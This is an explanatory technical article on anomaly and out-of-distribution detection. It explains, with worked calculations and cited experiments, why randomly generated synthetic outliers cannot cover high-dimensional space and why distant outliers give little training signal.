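# Why random outliers cannot cover high-dimensional space, and what this means for anomaly and out-of-distribution detection

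## How can a detector learn what is normal from examples of what is not?

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that deviate markedly from the rest of the data, such as signs of card fraud, machine failure or network intrusion. Ordinary behaviour is easy to record in these settings, but examples of anomalies are scarce, so developers often make them up. They scatter artificial points around the ordinary data, label them as abnormal, and train a classifier to separate the two groups. This method has a sound mathematical basis. It needs very few artificial points for data with one or two coordinates, but when there are hundreds of coordinates, randomly scattered points cannot cover the space.

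### Normal data, outliers and density

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, used 16 months of outgoing network traffic from one computer in everyday use. For every hour they computed twelve numbers, such as the number of sessions, the average bytes per session and the number of distinct addresses contacted. This gave 11,664 points with twelve coordinates each, which they rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A detector for this computer should accept hours like these and raise an alarm when, say, an intruder starts copying files out.

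Normal data are the data a detector should accept. "Normal" here does not refer to the Gaussian distribution. An outlier, or anomaly, is an input that does not come from the process that produced the normal data. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) notes that some authors would call a dog among cats an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed an outlier and a cat of a new breed a novelty. The review drops this distinction because essentially the same methods are used for all three.

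An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a distribution other than the one a model was trained on. The term is most common for classifiers with several classes. A network that has learned to tell cats from dogs will still label a photograph of a lorry as a cat or a dog, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) warns that such answers can come with misleading confidence. The survey treats OOD detection and anomaly detection as separate research fields with different testing practices but largely the same ideas.

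Checking each coordinate against its usual range can miss outliers. Sipple (2020), in *Interpretable, Multidimensional, Multimodal Anomaly Detection with Negative Sampling*, gives the example of a thermostat that reports the room temperature and the temperature it is set to. Both readings can be ordinary while the gap between them shows that the heating has failed. A detector therefore needs a measure of how common the combination is, and the density of the normal data provides one. With every coordinate rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the density h(x) is the concentration of normal data around the point x divided by the concentration they would have if spread evenly through the whole box. Where h(x) = 4, normal data are four times as concentrated as in an even spread.

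The normal region is the set of points where the density exceeds a chosen threshold, usually written ρ. Statisticians call this a density level set. Its boundary separates it from the rest of the space. This definition is useful only if most of the normal data fit into a region of small volume. Ruff and colleagues call this the concentration assumption, and it allows outliers to turn up anywhere.

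The developer has to choose the threshold ρ, because the data do not determine it. A low ρ gives a large region, with few false alarms but many missed outliers, and a high ρ does the reverse. One convention is to take the smallest region that holds a given share of the normal data, such as 95%. For a standard bell curve, that region is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) points out that infinitely many other regions also hold 95% of the data, so choosing the smallest is only a convention. Any of these regions leaves out some normal data, so a detector of this kind may well reject a cat of a rare breed even when cats are the normal class.

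The "dimension" of the data can mean either of two numbers. The ambient dimension d is the number of coordinates used to write down an input, which is twelve in the traffic example. The intrinsic dimension m is the number of coordinates needed to describe how the normal data vary, and it can be lower. The twelve traffic features include the number of sessions, the number of distinct addresses, and the ratio of addresses to sessions, so any two of these determine the third. The same is true of sessions, distinct ports, and the ratio of ports to sessions. Two of the twelve features are therefore redundant, so the intrinsic dimension is at most ten. Ruff and colleagues give a clearer example, in which the normal data lie along two crescent-shaped curves in a plane, so d is 2 and m is 1.

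Most detectors output a score for how unusual an input is, and the threshold for flagging it is set later. The usual measure of how good such a score is is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector ranks a random outlier as more unusual than a random normal point. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. Sipple tested detectors on 60,425 readings from climate-control devices in Californian offices, including 1,921 outliers recorded when a room was too hot or too cold for its settings. His best detector reached an AUROC of 95%.

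### Two routes to a detector

The direct approach is to estimate the density of the normal data by fitting a model to the training data, then flag any new input whose estimated density is below the threshold. Ruff and colleagues say this approach generally needs the most samples. A full density contains the level sets for every possible threshold, and the detector needs only one of them. According to *Rethinking the Unsupervised Paradigm in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025), the amount of data needed for density estimation also grows exponentially with the number of features. Some neural density models also assign higher density to outliers than to normal data.

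The other route is to train a classifier on normal data and outliers, which raises the problem of where to get the outliers. Real outliers often don't resemble future ones. *Learning to Detect Cyber Attacks* (Zhou, Lau et al., 2024) gives the example of zero-day attacks, which exploit a software flaw before the defenders know about it and which attackers design to look unlike earlier attacks. A classifier trained only on known outliers can also mistake other kinds of outliers for normal data. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Lau, Zhou et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical blood pressure detector trained on healthy people and patients with high blood pressure. It labels a patient with very low blood pressure as healthy because it only compares the two groups, and such low readings, though rare in healthy people, are even rarer in patients with high blood pressure.

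Synthetic outliers, artificial points that a developer generates and labels as outliers, fill this gap. The simplest kind are uniform outliers, which the developer draws with equal probability from a whole box or ball around the normal data. Zhou and colleagues stress that synthetic outliers need not resemble any real attack. Their job is to supply a contrast, so that the classifier has to draw a line around the normal data, and anything beyond the line then triggers an alarm whatever its cause. (Developers can also borrow real data from elsewhere, such as random web images, as auxiliary outliers; the name for that practice is outlier exposure.)

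### Why the routes agree

A detector can be trained to separate normal data from random noise instead of estimating a density. If the noise is uniform, the ideal classifier accepts exactly a density level set, the region where the density of normal data exceeds some threshold.

Let the training set contain N points in the unit box, a share s of them normal and the remaining share 1 − s uniform outliers. Consider a tiny cell of volume v around a point x. The number of normal points to expect in the cell is N · s · h(x) · v. The outliers have density 1 everywhere, so the number of outliers to expect is N · (1 − s) · v. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives the probability that a training point found at x is normal:

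P(normal | x) = s·h(x) / (s·h(x) + 1 − s)

The classifier with the fewest errors accepts x when this probability exceeds 1/2. That happens exactly when s·h(x) is greater than 1 − s, or in other words when

h(x) > (1 − s)/s

The right-hand side is a constant, so the best classifier accepts the level set with threshold ρ = (1 − s)/s. Solving the first equation for h(x) also turns the classifier's output into an estimate of the density.

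Steinwart and colleagues proved this equivalence in 2005, after presenting an earlier version in a conference paper, *Density Level Detection is Classification*. Practitioners were already training classifiers against artificial points as a rule of thumb, and the proof showed when this is sound. It also covers imperfect classifiers. For any sequence of classifiers whose error rate approaches the lowest possible value, the volume on which the accepted region differs from the true normal region shrinks to zero, and the converse also holds. How fast the volume shrinks depends on how much of the space has a density close to the threshold, because even a large misplacement of the boundary there adds little to the error rate.

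The equivalence also means that a classifier's error rate can indicate how far an accepted region departs from the true one. That departure cannot be measured directly because the true region is unknown, but the error rate is easy to estimate from fresh normal data and fresh uniform outliers.

The proof treats the distribution of the synthetic outliers as part of the definition of an outlier. Using uniform outliers assumes that outliers are equally likely everywhere in the box, and a different distribution would give a different normal region. Older detectors that use no synthetic outliers often make the same assumption without stating it, as *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) observes of kernel density estimation and the one-class support vector machine. The guarantee also applies only in the limit of unlimited data, so it does not establish how many outliers a developer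 should generate.

The number of outliers is separate from the threshold, although the formula seems to tie them together. In training, Steinwart and colleagues gave the normal points a total weight of 1/(1 + ρ) and the outliers a total weight of ρ/(1 + ρ), regardless of how many there were of each. These weights determine which boundary the classifier should find, and the number of outliers affects how precisely it finds that boundary.

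On the traffic data, they trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, with 4,000 hours of normal traffic and 10,000 uniform outliers from the twelve-dimensional box. For comparison, they estimated the density directly with a mixture of Gaussians, a sum of several bell curves. The two detectors had nearly identical error rates at every threshold but one, and both did much better than a single Gaussian or a one-class support vector machine at nearly all thresholds. The error rates were measured on held-out normal traffic and another 100,000 uniform outliers, with no recorded attacks, so the experiment is stronger evidence for the equivalence than for either detector's ability to catch an intruder.

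### A worked example on a line

In a one-dimensional example, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the normal data have density 4 between 0.4 and 0.6 and density 0.25 elsewhere. The middle interval then holds 4 × 0.2 = 80% of the normal data, and the remaining 20% lie outside it. Mixing these data with an equal number of uniform outliers gives s = 1/2 and a threshold of ρ = 1.

The ideal classifier outputs 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8 inside the middle stretch and 0.25/(0.25 + 1) = 0.2 outside it. It therefore accepts the interval [0.4, 0.6] and rejects everything else, which is the same result as thresholding the true density at 1. Any share of normal data between 20% and 80% would give the same interval here, because it puts the density threshold between 0.25 and 4.

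Even this ideal classifier has an error rate of 20%, because a fifth of the normal data lie outside the interval and a fifth of the uniform outliers land inside it. Its AUROC, with ties counting half, is 80%. Training cannot improve these figures because the two groups overlap.

How precisely a classifier can find the interval depends on how many outliers it has. Suppose that normal data are plentiful, that the classifier may accept any single interval, and that it has 40 uniform outliers, whose total weight equals that of the normal data. Moving the right-hand end of the correct interval outward from 0.6 takes in a little more normal data and does not increase the training error until the end reaches an outlier, so training will overshoot at least that far. Forty points on a line of length 1 are about 0.025 apart, so the typical overshoot is about 0.025.

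Extending the interval further is rarely worthwhile. Each outlier accounts for 1/40 of the outliers' total weight, so where the normal data have a density of 0.25, the interval must grow by another 0.1 to include enough normal data to offset one outlier. The chance that all 40 outliers miss a given stretch of length 0.1 is 0.9 to the power of 40, or about 1.5%. Inward errors tend to be smaller, because the normal data there are sixteen times as dense.

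The trained classifier will accept roughly [0.375, 0.625], with an error rate of about 22%, compared with the ideal 20%. A few dozen random points locate the boundary accurately enough for most purposes, and 400 would locate it about ten times as precisely.

They can do this because the boundary is only two points, and 40 outliers on a line leave no wide gap beside either of them. With more coordinates, the boundary becomes a curve, then a surface, then a surface of d − 1 dimensions, and the outliers must leave no wide gap anywhere along it. Sipple's experiments seem encouraging. He used between 30 and 60 uniform outliers for each normal point, and reported that the suitable ratio did not appear to grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But his benchmark datasets had only 4 to 36 coordinates, and Zhou and colleagues object that he tried only a small range of ratios. WADI, a sensor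 dataset common in this research, has 122 features, and a colour image of just 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. Sipple's experiments don't show how many random points would be needed in spaces that large.

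## How many random points does it take to cover a high-dimensional space?

Forty random outliers were enough for the example on the line because each end of the interval had an outlier close to it. A set of points covers a region if every point in the region is within a fixed distance of at least one member of the set. Lau and colleagues describe the purpose of uniform outliers in similar terms, saying that they should mark the "open space", the regions that hold no data, as anomalous. The number of points needed to cover a region depends mainly on its dimension.

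### Counting cells

Dividing the line from 0 to 1 into 10 equal cells and putting a point in each leaves no place on the line more than 0.1 from a point. A square with 10 cells along each side has 100 cells, a cube has 1,000, and a box in d dimensions has 10^d. At this resolution, the twelve traffic features of Steinwart and colleagues span 10^12 cells, the 122 features of WADI span 10^122, and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels spans 10^3,072.

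The same calculation can be reversed to find the finest grid that a given number of outliers can fill. Steinwart and colleagues trained their classifier with 10,000 uniform outliers. In twelve dimensions, a grid with two cells per axis has 4,096 cells, and a grid with three cells per axis has 531,441. So 10,000 points can fill a grid that separates low values of each feature from high ones, but they can't fill a finer grid.

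This problem is usually called the curse of dimensionality. According to *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026), the mathematician Richard Bellman coined the term to describe how volume grows exponentially as dimensions are added.

The grid count is too optimistic in one respect, because in high dimensions a point in every cell does not guarantee that the nearest point is close. A cell with sides of 0.1 has a diagonal of 0.1 times the square root of d, which is 0.14 in the plane but 1 in 100 dimensions, as long as the edge of the whole box. A proper count therefore has to start from distance.

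### Counting by distance

Take a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, meaning all the places within distance 1 of a centre, and ask for a set of points such that every place in the ball lies within distance ε of one of them. Each point then takes care of a small ball of radius ε around itself. Shrinking a shape by a factor ε in every direction multiplies its volume by ε^d, so each small ball has ε^d times the volume of the large one. N small balls cover at most a share N·ε^d of it, even if they never overlap. Covering all of it therefore takes at least

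N ≥ (1/ε)^d

points. With ε = 1/2, that is 1,024 points in 10 dimensions and more than 10^30 in 100. A looser standard lowers the base of the exponential but does not remove it. At ε = 1 a single point in the centre would do, yet at ε = 0.9 a cover in 1,000 dimensions still takes more than 10^45 points.

We can also bound the size of the smallest cover from above. Suppose we choose points in the ball one at a time, each more than ε from all earlier ones, until no more can be added. These points form a cover, because any uncovered point could still have been added. The balls of radius ε/2 around them don't overlap, and all of them fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2, so comparing volumes shows that there are at most (2/ε + 1)^d points. For ε = 1/2, the smallest cover therefore has between 2^d and 5^d points.

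Covering most of the space instead of all of it does little to reduce the number of points needed. Even half of the ball takes at least (1/ε)^d / 2 points. With ε = 1/2, a million points cover at most 0.1% of the ball in 30 dimensions and less than one part in 10^24 in 100 dimensions.

The volume bound holds wherever the points are placed. In their survey *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, Steinbuss and Böhm (2020) tried Latin hypercube sampling, a more orderly alternative to random draws. It divides each axis into n intervals for n points and places the points so that no two share an interval on any axis. The resulting outliers were about as useful for detection as those from methods designed for the purpose, but the n points still occupy only n of the grid's n^d cells.

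Random placement increases the number of points needed because some land where others already are. Suppose the region consists of K cells of equal volume. When j cells are still empty, the next random point hits one of them with probability j/K, so filling another cell takes K/j points on average. Adding these averages from j = K down to j = 1 gives a total of roughly K·(ln K + 0.58) points. This is known as the coupon-collector problem. Filling all 100 cells of a grid takes about 519 random points on average. After 100 points, about 37 cells are still empty.

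The line with 40 outliers had the same weakness. Its widest gap averages about 0.1, four times the typical one.

Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, calculated how well random points cover a region when coverage is measured by distance instead of by cells. The covering radius is the radius of the largest empty ball centred in the region, which is also the smallest ε for which every location in the region is within ε of a point. For N random points in a d-dimensional cube, ball or sphere, it shrinks in proportion to (log N / N)^(1/d), compared with (1/N)^(1/d) for the best placement. Covering the region to within ε therefore takes on the order of ε^(−d)·log(1/ε) random points, or ε^(−d) optimally placed ones. These rates hold for a fixed dimension as N grows, with constants that depend on the dimension.

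Reznikov and Saff regard this as fairly good performance for random points, which is consistent with the coupon-collector sum. With 10 cells per axis, ln K is about 2.3·d, so twelve dimensions take about 28 random points per cell. That factor is small compared with the 10^12 cells. Random placement somewhat increases the number of points needed, but the high dimension makes a cover impractical even with careful placement.

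### Covering only the boundary

Covering only the boundary of the normal region, to avoid wasting outliers far from it, helps little. The boundary has one dimension fewer than the space, so the number of points needed is still exponential in d − 1. Suppose the normal region fills the middle 8 of the 10 cells along every axis. The layer of cells around it then contains 10^d − 8^d cells, which is 36% of the box in two dimensions and 93% in twelve.

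The number of outliers needed still grows exponentially with dimension under a much weaker requirement. If the normal region is a ball, we can require only that every direction from its centre has an outlier within 60°. This is a loose tolerance, because two points on the ball's surface that are 60° apart are as far from each other as each is from the centre. Each outlier covers a cap, the part of the sphere within 60° of the outlier's direction. If each cap covers only a small fraction of the sphere, the developer needs many outliers.

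The mathematician Keith Ball (1997), in *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry*, bounds that share with a short argument:

1. Join every place in the cap to the centre of the ball. The result is a solid cone with a rounded end, and it fills the same share of the ball's volume as the cap does of the sphere's surface.
2. This cone fits inside a smaller ball, centred halfway along the cone's axis, with a radius of √(3/4), or about 0.87.
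3. The smaller ball has (3/4)^(d/2) times the volume of the full one, and this number is at most e^(−d/8).

Covering all directions therefore takes at least e^(d/8) outliers. That is more than 10^54 in 1,000 dimensions and more than 10^166 for the small colour image (3,072 coordinates). These figures are low because the last step rounds loosely. Using (3/4)^(d/2) directly gives more than 10^62 in 1,000 dimensions. Ball shows that 4^d well-placed points are always enough.

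The bound is small in low dimensions. It is only 5 outliers at d = 12 and about 4 million at d = 122, which a developer could generate. At a tolerance of 60°, covering the space becomes impossible in practice only with several hundred coordinates, but a finer tolerance makes it impossible with far fewer.

Caps shrink as the dimension grows because directions in a high-dimensional space are mostly close to perpendicular. In 1,000 dimensions, two random directions almost always meet at an angle between 85° and 95°. Keith Ball describes a related fact about volume. The radius of a ball of volume 1 grows roughly with the square root of the dimension, yet about 96% of the ball's volume stays inside a slab of width 1 through its centre, whichever way the slab faces. A random outlier is therefore nearly perpendicular to almost any direction the developer cares about.

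### Where random points land

Besides the number of points a cover needs, we can calculate how many of the generated points land in or near the normal region. Steinbuss and Böhm found that the most common way to make artificial outliers is to draw points uniformly from a box around the data. Some developers set the edges of the box at each feature's smallest and largest values, and others widen that range by 10% or 20%.

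Tax (2001), in *One-class classification*, a doctoral thesis, considered normal data that fill a ball and outliers drawn from the cube that just encloses it. The share of the cube that the ball takes up is also the chance that a random outlier lands inside it:

| Dimensions | Share of the cube inside the ball | Random outliers per hit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 400 |
| 20 | 0.0000025% (2.5 × 10⁻⁸) | 40 million |
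| 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 5 × 10⁶⁹ |

Tax concluded that the ball would reject every outlier drawn from the cube, no matter how many the developer drew. This is strictly true only in the limit of infinite dimension, but at 100 dimensions the difference does not matter in practice. For this reason, he kept most of his artificial datasets to 10 dimensions or fewer.

The remaining volume lies towards the corners. In a cube from −1 to 1 on every axis, the middle of each face is 1 from the centre and each corner is √d away. The square of a random coordinate averages 1/3, so a typical random point is about √(d/3) from the centre. In 100 dimensions that is 5.8, while the ball's radius is 1.

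Sampling from a ball instead of a box removes the corners, but most points still land far from the center. In d dimensions, the part of a ball within a fraction r of its radius holds r^d of its volume, so in 160 dimensions half of all uniform points lie in the outermost 0.4% of the radius. What these distant points contribute to training is a separate question from how many points land nearby.

### An early measurement

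Tax and Duin (2001), in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers*, ran into this problem in practice. They used support vector data description, which fits the smallest ball that holds nearly all the normal examples. A Gaussian kernel, a measure of similarity that fades with distance, lets the boundary follow the shape of the data. The user chooses the kernel's width and the share of normal examples that may fall outside the boundary. The boundary is a plain ball when the kernel is wide and follows smaller details of the data as the kernel narrows.

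Tax and Duin used artificial outliers to make this choice automatically, picking the settings with the lowest average of two error rates: the share of normal examples the detector rejects and the share of artificial outliers it accepts. With uniform outliers, the second rate estimates how much volume the detector accepts, so it should penalise boundaries that are too loose.

They expected problems in high dimensions and illustrated them with two cubes, one with edges of length 1 for the normal data and one with edges 10% longer for the outliers. They stated that the larger cube has 2.6 times the volume of the smaller one in 10 dimensions and more than 3,000 times in 20. The figure for 10 dimensions is right, but the ratio in 20 dimensions is 1.1^20, or about 6.7, and it reaches 3,000 only at about 84 dimensions. A ratio above 3,000 in 20 dimensions would require edges about 50% longer than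 those of the smaller cube. The ratio still grows exponentially with dimension, and this growth led them to draw outliers from a ball fitted to the data instead of a box.

The test images contained a cross-shaped area of one texture surrounded by another. For every pixel, Tax and Duin cut out the surrounding patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which gave 256 numbers. The detector learned from 400 patches of the texture in the cross, and patches of the other texture served as real outliers for testing only. The researchers compressed the 256 numbers to 160, 35 or 12 with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then tuned the settings with 100,000 artificial outliers. For the first image, averages over five runs were as follows:

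| Dimensions | Source of artificial outliers | Normal patches rejected | Artificial outliers accepted | Real outliers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 | Ball | 4.9% | 0.00% | 41.9% |
| 35 | Ball | 3.0% | 1.4% | 40.0% |
| 12 | Ball | 6.5% | 5.0% | 15.6% |
| 12 | Box | 1.6% | 0.01% | 50.7% |

At 160 dimensions, essentially none of the 100,000 artificial outliers fell inside the boundary. Tightening the boundary could not reduce that number further, so the procedure chose settings that rejected few normal patches. The resulting boundary was close to a ball, and it accepted 42% of the real outliers even though its measured error on the artificial ones was zero.

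If a ball-shaped boundary has nine tenths the radius of the ball that holds the 100,000 outliers, then by the volume formula about 28,000 of them would land inside it in 12 dimensions and about 2,500 in 35 dimensions. In 160 dimensions, the expected number is 0.005.

The detector could work in 160 dimensions. Tax and Duin tried twelve combinations of settings by hand, and the best rejected 16.7% of normal patches and accepted 3.5% of real outliers. These two error rates averaged 10.1%, compared with 23.4% for the automatically chosen settings. Using artificial outliers to choose the settings had failed, but finding the best manual combination required real outliers, which a developer would not normally have.

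The improvement at 12 dimensions is harder to interpret because compression changes the data as well as the volume, and the 12 remaining features carry only about half of the original variance. At 35 dimensions, more than a thousand artificial outliers landed inside the boundary, yet the detector accepted nearly as many real outliers as at 160 dimensions. The comparison between ball and box is cleaner because it uses the same patches and 12 features and changes only the source of the artificial outliers. Moving from the ball to the box cut the share of artificial outliers inside the boundary from 5% to 0.01%. The share of real outliers accepted rose from 15.6% to 50.7%, an increase far larger than the variation between runs.

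A detector can still fail even when enough artificial outliers fall inside its boundary. On a third image, the tuned detector accepted about 10% of the artificial outliers, enough for a sound volume estimate, but it also accepted 98.9% of the real outliers. The background texture in that image consisted of shorter versions of the straws in the normal texture. Its patches lay inside the cluster of normal patches, so no number of uniform outliers could have separated the two textures with those features.

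Tax and Duin judged the method feasible up to about 30 dimensions. They used 1,000 artificial outliers for a two-dimensional toy dataset and needed 100,000 for images of handwritten digits compressed to about 30 numbers each. Almost all of Sipple's benchmarks are within that range, so his results do not conflict with theirs.

### The premise behind the count

The geometry above shows how many points it takes to have an example near every location in the space. A detector needs such a cover only if it learns nothing about a location without an example nearby.

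Many detectors come close to satisfying the premise. Bengio, Delalleau and Le Roux, in *The Curse of Highly Variable Functions for Local Kernel Machines*, call a learning method local if what it learns about a point depends mostly on nearby training examples. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel are local in this sense. Such methods assume that similar inputs should have similar outputs, which justifies extending a label from an example to its surroundings but no further.

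Even for a local method, the number of examples needed depends on how often the correct answer changes from place to place, according to Bengio and colleagues. A smooth boundary may take far fewer examples than one that twists along every dimension, which can take exponentially many. They also argue that non-local methods can learn some highly variable functions from few examples, if those functions have short descriptions that the methods can exploit.

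In an extreme case, the normal region is known to be a ball around a given centre, and a detector only has to learn the radius. Forty outliers whose distances from the centre are spread evenly between zero and twice the true radius would determine the radius about as precisely in 1,000 dimensions as in two. In 1,000 dimensions, almost every direction would have no outlier within 60°, but this would not affect the estimate. Real data rarely come with such a guarantee, but they may have other structure that lets a detector work without a cover.

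Worst-case counts can also overstate what a method needs in practice. *Witnesses Explain Anomalies* (2026) describes a detector that searches random directions for one in which an anomaly stands out. In the worst case, the useful directions form a cap whose share of the sphere shrinks roughly like (τ/√d)^(d−1), where d is the dimension and τ measures how far the anomaly must stand out. The number of directions needed for a worst-case guarantee therefore grows very quickly with d. But a fixed number was enough in the experiments. The paper takes this as evidence that the useful caps in real data are much larger than in the worst case.

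Tax and Duin advised anyone who trains an ordinary classifier on artificial outliers to choose a local one, because the classifier has to draw a closed boundary around the normal data and reject everything remote. A non-local classifier also labels points in regions where it had no training data, and those labels can be wrong. For example, a straight line in the plane may separate the normal data from every outlier in the training set and still accept every point on the normal side, however far from the data.

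## Why do distant outliers say so little about the boundary?

In 160 dimensions, Tax and Duin's artificial outliers were too far away to tighten the boundary. Distant outliers can be just as unhelpful in two dimensions, where covering the space takes few points. In *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) showed this with two clusters of normal data inside a square from −50 to 50 on both axes. They trained a small neural network to tell the clusters apart and to assign them equal probability when given an outlier, so a confident answer should mean that the input is normal.

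With 100 outliers from the whole square, the network was still confident in areas without normal data near the clusters. When the 100 outliers came from a smaller square, from −20 to 20, it was confident only on the clusters and undecided everywhere else, including the outer part of the large square, which contained no outliers.

The small square has 16% of the large one's area, so only about 16 of the first 100 outliers fell inside it. Matching the second set's density near the clusters would have taken about 625 outliers from the large square, or 6.25 times as many. Lee and colleagues expect that more outliers would have fixed the first network, but they consider this infeasible for real data. The large square's sides are 2.5 times as long as the small one's, and with the same ratio in 100 dimensions, the factor of 6.25 becomes 2.5^100, or about 6 × 10^39.

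The demonstration is a picture of one small network, without error rates. A calculation in 100 dimensions shows more precisely what goes wrong.

### Many boundaries fit the same data

Suppose each of the 100 coordinates of the normal data is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the developer draws outliers uniformly from −5 to 5 on every axis. The squared distance from the centre, or squared radius, is the sum of the 100 squared coordinates. Its mean is 100 for the normal data (standard deviation 14) and 833 for the outliers (standard deviation 75).

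In a typical draw of 10,000 points of each kind, the outermost normal point has a squared radius of about 160 and the innermost outlier about 560. Any sphere with a squared radius between these values separates the two samples perfectly. A sphere of squared radius 200 excludes fewer than two normal points in a million, and one of squared radius 500 includes about one outlier in a million. Yet the larger sphere has 2.5^50, or about 8 × 10^19, times the volume of the smaller one.

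If a fault doubles every coordinate of a normal point, the point's squared radius rises to about 400. The smaller sphere rejects that point, but the larger one usually accepts it and misses the fault.

The training data fit both spheres equally well, so the result depends on the learning method. A method that puts the boundary halfway across the gap would choose a squared radius of about 360. If the developer had used a box twice as wide, the innermost outlier would be at a squared distance of about 2,240, and the halfway boundary would be at about 1,200. The normal data are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of box moved the boundary.

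The boundary doesn't have to be a sphere, either. Consider a detector that adds up the squares of the first 50 coordinates and accepts any point whose total is below 150. These totals average 50 for normal data and 417 for outliers, and the detector makes fewer than one error in a million on either group. But it ignores the other 50 coordinates, so a point it accepts can have any values there. Training may well produce a different detector, but a sample of 10,000 outliers would almost certainly contain none that this one misclassifies.

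If normal data and outliers have equal total weight, the ideal classifier puts the boundary where their densities are equal, at a squared radius of 277. Fewer than 3 in 10^18 uniform outliers land inside that sphere, so a developer would have to draw more than 10^17 of them to expect one there.

Even the ideal boundary may not be the one the developer wants. For example, the developer may want the smallest region that holds 95% of the normal data, which is a sphere of squared radius 124. That sphere would be the ideal boundary only if the outliers had about 10^33 times the total weight of the normal data.

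Statisticians met the same difficulty when using artificial noise to estimate densities. In *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012) fit a density model by training a classifier to distinguish data from noise of known density. They warn that if the noise is too different from the data, the classifier may separate the two without learning much about the data's structure.

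### The training signal fades

Neural detectors commonly use the logistic loss. The network gives each input a score f, and the probability it assigns to "normal" is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−f))

An outlier contributes log(1 + e^f) to the loss. The slope of this expression with respect to f is e^f/(1 + e^f), which is P again. The push that an outlier gives to its own score is therefore proportional to the probability of "normal" that it still receives. Once the network confidently rejects an outlier, that outlier has almost no further effect on training:

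| Score of the outlier | Probability of "normal" | Outliers needed to match one on the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (on the boundary) | 0.5 | 1 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 75 |
| −10 | 0.00005 | 11,000 |
| −20 | 0.000000002 | 240 million |

In the 100-dimensional example, the ideal score is (277 − r²)/2, where r is the radius. A typical outlier would score about −278, so its probability of being "normal" would be about 10^−121, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero.

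Distant outliers do matter at the start of training, when the network can't yet separate them from normal data and the loss gradient with respect to each outlier's score is about 0.5 in magnitude. Together they move the boundary away from themselves. After that, training can keep lowering the loss by scaling up all the scores by the same factor, which doesn't move the boundary.

The same thing happens to normal points, whose push is proportional to 1 − P. *The Optimal Noise in Noise-Contrastive Learning Is Not What You Think* (Chehab, Gramfort and Hyvärinen, 2022) gives a formula for the accuracy of noise-contrastive estimation that weights each data point by this factor. A point that the classifier already recognises with near certainty therefore adds almost nothing to the estimate's accuracy.

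*Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) calculates how quickly the signal fades in a simple case. The data and noise are one-dimensional Gaussians with variance 1 and means a distance R apart. The learner knows the shape of the data's distribution and has to find its mean and a normalising constant. When R is large, the lowest achievable loss is about e^(−R²/8), and the slope and curvature of the loss near the solution shrink at a similar rate. The value of e^(−R²/8) is about 4 in a million at R = 10 and about 2 × 10^−22 at R = 20.

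They proved that gradient descent with ordinary step sizes, starting from the noise's mean, then needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with R². Newton's method, which also uses curvature, still needs exponentially many steps at its usual step size. More data would not help, because the proofs already assume the learner knows the exact slope, as if it had unlimited samples.

Normalised gradient descent remedies this part of the problem by taking steps of a fixed length, however small the slope. Liu and colleagues proved that it finds the mean in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with R. On images of handwritten digits, it also lowered the loss much faster than ordinary gradient descent within 2,000 steps. But the proof again assumes access to the exact slope. With a finite sample, the direction of each step depends on the few points that the classifier still labels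 with low confidence, and there may be no such points near the boundary.

### Samples that rarely overlap

The shortage of informative points also makes estimates unreliable. A classifier trained against uniform outliers estimates h(x), the ratio of the density of normal data to the uniform density. The true ratio averages 1 over the box, so its average over a large enough sample of uniform outliers should be close to 1.

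In the 100-dimensional example, though, the ratio at a typical outlier is about 10^−121. The average reaches 1 only because extremely rare outliers land among the normal data, where the ratio is around 10^38. A sample of a million outliers would almost certainly contain none of these, so its average would be practically zero.

The variance of the ratio determines how many outliers are needed. For a single coordinate, the mean square of the ratio is about 2.82. The coordinates are independent, so their mean squares multiply, giving 2.82^100, or about 10^45, for all 100. Averaging over N outliers divides the variance by N, so it would take about 10^45 outliers to bring the standard error down to 1, which is the size of the quantity being estimated.

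*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same multiplication in sequences of events, where steps take the place of coordinates. Even a mild mismatch at each step makes the variance grow exponentially with the number of steps.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common measure of how much two distributions differ. Here it is the average of the natural logarithm of h(x) over the normal data, measured in nats. According to Chen and colleagues, the number of samples needed to estimate averages by reweighting grows exponentially with this divergence. In the 100-dimensional example, the divergence is about 88 nats, and e^88 is about 10^38.

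Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, found that classifiers often estimate the density ratio very badly once the divergence between the two distributions exceeds about 20 nats, a gap they call a "density chasm". A classifier can still tell the two distributions apart almost perfectly in such cases.

A one-dimensional example helps isolate the cause. The data came from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.000001 and the noise from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1. The classifier had the correct form and only one unknown parameter, which was fitted by grid search, so neither the model nor the optimiser could be at fault. Even with 10,000 samples, the estimate was far from the truth, and the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. The divergence in this example is about 13 nats, so the 20-nat figure is a rule of thumb, and smaller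 divergences can also cause this problem.

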